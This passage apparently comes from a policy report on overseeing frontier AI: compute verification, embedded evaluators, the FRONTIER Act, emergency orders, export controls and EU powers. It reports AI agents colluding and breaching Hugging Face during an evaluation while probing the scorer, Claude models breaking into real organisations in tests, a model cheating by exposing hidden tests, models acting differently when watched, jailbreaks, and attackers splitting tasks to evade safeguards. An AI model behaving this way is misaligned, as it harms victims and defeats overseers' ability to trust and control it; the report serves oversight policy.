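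No official could have learned any of this from the application, because it did not include the manuals and the forecast was wrong for a reason that arose only during the run. Still, the 52 percent figure is evidence only about a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure such results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test.

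### Verifying the run

Once training is under way, officials can compare the developer's logs with bills and meter readings, whereas beforehand they could only compare the plan with contracts.

Inspectors should probably start with the cloud provider's bill. Over 73 days, 30,000 chips supply about 52.6 million chip-hours. If the developer's own logs account for 95 percent of them, the missing 5 percent amounts to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Crashes and idle time could explain the gap. The missing compute is far too little for a hidden second project of the same size, but enough for a lot of undeclared fine-tuning. At the data centre, inspectors can count the chips, read the power meter and see which machines the network connects.

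Governments can also require providers to report large customers without waiting for an inspection. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models above 10²⁶ operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Provider reports help only if providers know who their customers really are. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

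None of these records shows what the chips were computing. The usual starting point for that problem is Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. The paper proposes that software built into each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short number that identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs. An inspector could later read the fingerprints from some of the chips and ask the developer to show which run produced them. To check the answer, the inspector would repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they led from one saved checkpoint to the next. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a large cluster out of unrecorded chips.

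The first check works well with small samples. Suppose the developer secretly uses 3,000 of its 30,000 chips to train another model. An inspector who examines 50 chips at random has about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing all 3,000.

Repeating parts of the training is less reliable. Suppose the inspector divides the main run into 1,000 stretches and repeats ten at random, which uses 1 percent of the run's compute. If the developer lied about 300 of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one lie is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. If it lied about only ten, the chance is just under 10 percent. Ten may be enough to hide an important change, because a small batch of data late in training can change a model's behavior substantially, as the experiments with insecure code showed. The repeated stretch will also rarely match the original exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different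 order and round them differently. The inspector has to allow some difference, and a developer could hide small changes within it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues review six largely independent methods of verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance in these ways, but that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

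Checks on the location of chips are further along than most other checks. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This information helps a government find an undeclared site, but it does not show whether the chips there are training a weather model or a frontier model.

The review by Baker and colleagues concerns states that distrust each other. A national authority has an easier job because it can enter a company's buildings, question its employees under oath and prosecute it for falsifying logs. With bills, meters, logs and interviews, the authority could probably verify the size of a large training run today, but it could not yet prove to a sceptic exactly which data went into the run.

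### Harm before release

Periodic inspections suit problems that grow over weeks, as a model's score on a test does. The incidents of 2026 developed much faster.

Hugging Face was breached from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when the breach occurred. METR reported on 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

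An inspector who came every two weeks would probably have missed all three days of the attack. Even an inspector in the building might have missed it, because the agents were taking a test and the training logs would have shown nothing unusual. Only continuous monitoring of what the agents did, with an automatic stop, could have limited the damage. Preventing the attack would have required better isolation beforehand.

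Internal use can also reveal problems that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Its persistence made it good at hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. When OpenAI let some staff use the model, it saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught, so it paused access and turned the failures into new tests. This is uncomfortable for people who depend on those tests, because the company learned about the failures by letting them happen on a small scale.

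Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR has also been investigating those incidents.

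Both companies then paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for models meant for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI paused work again in September over an agent's internet access, after an incident on the 20th.

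These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop a large run for weeks and survive. However, each company chose what to stop, when to stop and when to start again. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as claiming that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

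Periodic inspection also comes too late to stop theft, because discovering on day 73 that someone copied a checkpoint on day 60 does not recover the copy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR reports that the signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

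Anthropic has gone further so far. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require certain narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, and that METR researchers on other projects cannot see the team's work.

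Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of the three levels Reuters describes. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level, where an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though according to Clubic it admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government and stay whether or not the bank wants them, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

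OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four evaluators have separate assignments:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
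- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training, and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
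- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's assignment is the closest any outsider has publicly come to the checkpoint inspection in the example. METR can choose its own priorities within the run, but thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company.

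Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, but an employee is unlikely to report a problem to an evaluator if OpenAI must be involved first.

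Evaluators' financial ties to the companies raise a separate doubt about their independence. Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with it, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Reuters notes the more basic problem that the companies choose their own evaluators.

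None of the evaluators can stop a run. They can only report what they find and hope that the company or the public reacts.

### Licensing the inspectors

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require such evaluators to get a licence from the Commerce Department to assess the biggest developers. The bill calls these evaluators independent verification organisations. Developers would not need a licence to train a model.

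To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for how it will assess risk. The government must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives the verifier a reason to document the problems it finds. In return, nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

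A developer in the top size tier would have to hire a verifier and promptly give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the planned response is enough. If an earlier finding stopped being true, the verifier would have to report this within a week. These duties would cover internal use as well as released models.

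This is a big improvement on OpenAI's pilots in access and permanence, but it is weaker on consequences. The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

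The bill would also require developers to report a critical safety incident, such as theft of weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. For OpenAI, the 72-hour period would have started around July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

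Under one provision, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement only superficially resembles a licence for developers. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contact people, and the penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, compared with about $1.4 million a day for the example project's chips.

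### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

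The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order lapses after at most 45 days, or sooner if the developer promptly asks for a hearing. A developer that asks on the first day must get a decision within 30 days, and the order ends seven days after the decision, on day 37 at the latest. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

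To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding, before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Developers can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, and the order normally stays in force during the challenge. Courts can review a provisional order on its own only on constitutional grounds. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to prison.

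This is a reasonable compromise for an emergency. The government can act within hours but cannot restrict a company's model indefinitely on suspicion alone. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June would have to follow these rules if the government based it on such a risk.

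The power fits the checkpoint case less well. A score of 52 percent is worrying, but it is not an imminent catastrophe, so the Secretary could not have ordered the developer to drop the manuals or delay post-training. The definition of a frontier model is also a problem, because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and by day 73 the example model has had only 7.5 × 10²⁵. The Secretary could argue that the developer was already developing a frontier model, but the developer's lawyers would argue that no frontier model existed yet. A drafter could avoid this dispute by adding the planned total of operations to the definition.

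### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's draft bill, which it began circulating among lawmakers in October, has the same thresholds for harm but would leave the decision to a judge. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes a power to block a model's release or use, which may not cover a training run. The draft would also require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme. It would override some state laws.

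Anthropic has reasons to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. A government that can stop a company's main product on its own authority can use that power to punish a critic. Involving a judge could cause delay, though American judges can issue temporary orders within a day when the evidence is ready. A judge with no technical staff may have more trouble deciding whether 700 misbehaving agents are about to cause $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

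Neither text was law in December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September. By 17 September the timetable had slipped, and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 1 December Lau and colleagues reported only that Representative Trahan was reworking the bill. Anthropic's draft does not appear to have been introduced in Congress.

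Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again under new Democratic majorities in both chambers. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. An auditor would have to look for such involvement by AI systems inside the company, while the successors were being built.

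## Evaluation before and after release

Evaluators with a finished model can measure what the review board could only forecast. In the example, anyone with access could now run the hard programming test. The finished model also has features that a checkpoint midway through the main run lacks, such as trained refusals, filters that screen requests, and the tools customers will use. Evaluators can therefore try to break the safeguards as well as measure the model's abilities.

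### A release review from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models but has no power to block them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI tested the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

In a release review, evaluators first need to know which version of the model they have, whether its safeguards are on, and whether they can read its reasoning. If they have only the version that customers will get, they may mistake the model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

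Next they choose the tasks. AISI used two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, which tests one skill at a time. In a cyber range, it attacks a simulated network and must carry out many steps in sequence. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on computers that run industrial machinery.

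The evaluators also set the model's instructions, access and token budget. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it the network access a criminal would have after breaking in. It allowed the model up to 50 million tokens on each of the harder capture-the-flag challenges and up to 100 million on each attempt at a cyber range.

Evaluators then run every task several times, because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. AISI averaged five runs on the capture-the-flag challenges and ten on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the whole simulated company in The Last Ones, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos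 Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

Finally, evaluators have to judge what the scores mean outside the test. AISI concluded that the model could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks because its test ranges had no defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

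A regulator with power over release should write down its decision rule before it sees the scores. For example, a model that takes over the simulated company even once in ten attempts might be released only to vetted security teams until its safeguards pass a separate test. Without such a rule, the developer and the officials will argue about what three successes in ten attempts mean while the release waits, and the officials can't easily show that they would have treated another developer the same way.

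### What the scores leave open

A failed attempt does not prove that a model lacks the ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on a set of tasks where the institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models across the years. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. An evaluator who had stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded a weakness that an attacker could remove by spending more money on tokens. On the ranges, where the limit was 40 times higher, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

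The model failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the range, so AISI never found out how it would have handled the rest, including the industrial machinery. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. A regulator that had cleared the model because of the earlier failure would have been relying on an out-of-date result within weeks.

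Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Two equally good versions of a model could differ by three or more successes in ten about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation, however, because the newer version also succeeded on a range that the older one never finished. A model that succeeds on one attempt in four has about a 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, and an attacker can try thousands of times.

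Scores can also overstate a model's ability, since a model may pass a test without doing the task. A common measure of AI agents is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models OpenAI launched in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the secret tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

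| How METR counted the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first scoring method and restricted under the other two. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right if the question is whether the model can do honest engineering, but a model that is good at finding hidden files would also be useful to someone who wants to break into computers. A regulator would have to choose the scoring method in advance and have people read the records of what the model did.

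METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review the text and could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

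Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks no traditional evaluation before release could settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. This is an argument for the embedded evaluators who have since started work at both companies.

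Testing also carries risk. AISI published an incident report after an exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges.

### Two releases in June 2026

The United States had no law on release reviews in the summer of 2026, but its government intervened in two releases within a month.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI. The text published by the White House gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech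 Policy Press. Some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American drug regulator, but the signed order made the arrangement voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, Anthropic received the letter that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but Dario Amodei refused.

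Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the user asked the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail.

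The legal basis was new too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested otherwise and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Because the government has withdrawn the controls, the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

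White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The government then relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let about 100 American companies, agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as reserving the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. It had also blocked the jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

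Meanwhile, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had planned an open launch but agreed to the request, and the limited launch began on 26 June.

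Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the customers as approved by the Trump administration, and Lau and colleagues say that the White House vetted them. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, about two weeks late. According to DW, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

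### The argument over de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing regime, though none creates one alone. In its view, the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to a voluntary request, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline. The think tank, which opposes the administration on most things, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and to the lack of any role for Congress or the courts, which it thinks invites political abuse.

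The government's account is different. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, defended the Anthropic letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said no other department had to review the letter, because such letters follow a different process from licence applications.

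Kessler also gave the other side its best evidence when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that his bureau can restrict how widely a model spreads, and that companies tempted to ignore the order's procedure now know this.

Neither the letter of 12 June nor the request to OpenAI restricted training. The letter imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic, after release, and the requirement lasted 18 days. If the department had never replied to an application, Anthropic would have had to keep waiting. The request to OpenAI was not legally a licence requirement, because OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 without an answer. The threat behind the request still made refusal risky, and a developer deciding what to do next would be foolish to ignore it.

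The disclaimer in the executive order did not prevent any of this, because the Commerce Department used powers from outside the order. A drafter who wants to rule out licensing would have to restrict those powers too.

The bigger practical problem is that nobody outside the process knows the standard, so developers cannot prepare to meet it. The government finished its voluntary framework in early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government still had not released the text. Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". A statutory licence with published criteria and a deadline would in some ways have been easier on Anthropic than the export letter was.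 The company says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process.

The administration has since leaned towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

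### Watching a model in use

Some harms appear only when people with bad intentions start using a model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each operation.

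The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. Claude wasn't entirely reliable for the attackers, since it sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check the story. Still, Anthropic had direct evidence of what real attackers did and how they got past the safeguards, which no release review could have produced.

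Usage monitoring is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with the example model, and 1,000 of them are part of attacks. An automatic filter that catches 95 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise about 101,000 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1 percent would be real. The developer needs further filters to reduce the alerts to a number that people can review. It also has to keep the data so that it can connect conversations from the same account over days or weeks, since each step of a divided attack looks innocent. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5 and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers, some of whom presumably chose other products as a result.

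A rule requiring developers to report incidents to the government needs a deadline and a clear list of events, or companies will report late and inconsistently. Companies may sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would also require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report within 72 hours an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. This is a useful safeguard against a company that persuades itself its incident wasn't serious, but it works only if the evaluators see the incident.

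A released model also needs new tests when it changes. AISI drew this lesson from the newer Mythos checkpoint, which changed AISI's estimate of the model's abilities even though it wasn't a new product. But a developer that ships an update every two weeks can't wait 30 days for a review of each one. A regulator could instead require a short set of automatic tests for every update and a full review only when a score rises by more than an agreed amount. It could also require a full review whenever the developer gives the model a new kind of tool, such as control of a user's computer, even if the weights stay the same.

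When monitoring or tests reveal a problem, the developer can close an account, block one type of request, switch off a tool, or limit a dangerous ability to customers whose identity it has checked, all without withdrawing the model. The shutdown in June affected everybody because Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans. If the government wants to impose narrow restrictions without again shutting down the whole service, it should make developers build the controls before release and test that they work.

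Other governments have so far relied mostly on promises. In November 2026 Canada, France and four other countries joined ten AI companies in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

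### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone further than a promise. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. Its AI Office does most of the work. The Act gives the Commission four main powers over the companies that provide these models:

- **Information.** It can demand documents, including the results of the provider's own safety tests.
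- **Evaluation.** It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It may do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.
- **Corrective measures.** It can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
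- **Fines.** It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Before demanding corrective measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

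This process is much more orderly than the one Anthropic got in June. A published law that applies to every provider sets out the powers, the grounds for using them and the route of appeal. The process is also slower, and the Commission may struggle to act within hours in an emergency.

A provider does not need the Commission's approval before it puts a model on the market, so none of this is a release licence. The Commission's power to withdraw a model therefore mostly matters after people have begun to use it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

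As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or forced withdrawal under these powers, which is not very surprising after four months. It may have sent requests for information that neither side has made public. But nobody knows how well its staff can evaluate a frontier model against a provider's wishes until they have done it.

### Hosted models and published weights

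Withdrawal works well for a hosted model because every request goes through the developer's computers. The developer can change the safeguards for all users at once or turn the model off, as Anthropic did on the day it received the letter. Some damage remains because people keep the answers they have already received, but they can't get new ones.

Published weights are files that anyone can copy. If the example model takes up two terabytes, a person with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in about four and a half hours. Sixteen chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. A group that could never have trained such a model could run it in a small room, with no connection to the developer. An order to withdraw the weights a day after release can remove them from the main download sites but not from the disks of people who already have them.

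| Response after release | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice misuse | The developer can scan requests | The developer sees nothing of private use |
| Ban a user | It can close the account | It cannot |
| Repair a safeguard | It can update the model for everyone | It can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one or remove the safeguard |
| Test the model again after changes | It knows what it has changed | Thousands of people can make their own changes |
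| Withdraw the model | It can switch the model off in hours | It can stop official downloads, but the copies remain |

A review before a developer publishes a model's weights should be stricter than one for a hosted release. The evaluators should assume that users will remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it on dangerous material, and should do both themselves before testing it. They also need a larger margin for error. A model that fails to break into a network today using 100 million tokens may succeed in two years, when tokens are cheaper and people have written better software to direct it. A developer could restrict a hosted model by then, but a published one will still be available in its original form.

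Publishing a model's weights has advantages, and a rule that treated all published models as dangerous would do harm. Independent researchers need the weights for many experiments on how models work. The study that filtered biology papers out of the training data, for instance, had to fine-tune its models repeatedly, which no outsider could have done with a model that a company kept on its own servers. Customers who hold their own copy also can't lose it overnight because of a letter to the developer, as Anthropic's customers lost access in June. If several equally capable models are already available for download, blocking one more achieves little.

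A sensible compromise is to have the developer host the most capable models first and publish the weights some months later, if at all. During those months, monitoring would show how people try to misuse the model and which abilities the tests had missed, while the developer could still correct its mistakes. The delay would be less useful if competitors had published their own models, and a developer abroad could ignore it. If a dangerous model's weights do become public, the government has to protect the likely targets instead, for example by having software companies fix the flaws the model can find before attackers exploit them.

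## Delay, regulatory capacity, market power and legal limits

The most obvious cost of a training licence is idle hardware. A developer waiting for permission to train may have no other use for its chips, whereas it can use them for something else while officials review a finished model. The cost depends heavily on when the developer applies.

### What a month of waiting costs

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $4.8 million a day in total. A 30-day review with every chip idle would cost $144 million, adding about a fifth to the $696 million cost of a 145-day training run on the same chips. The $2 rate is an assumption, because rents vary with the chip and the contract. At $3, the idle month would cost $216 million.

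But few developers would wait for the chips to arrive before applying. A fuller estimate is:

cost = N × p × 24 × (R − L) × (1 − u)

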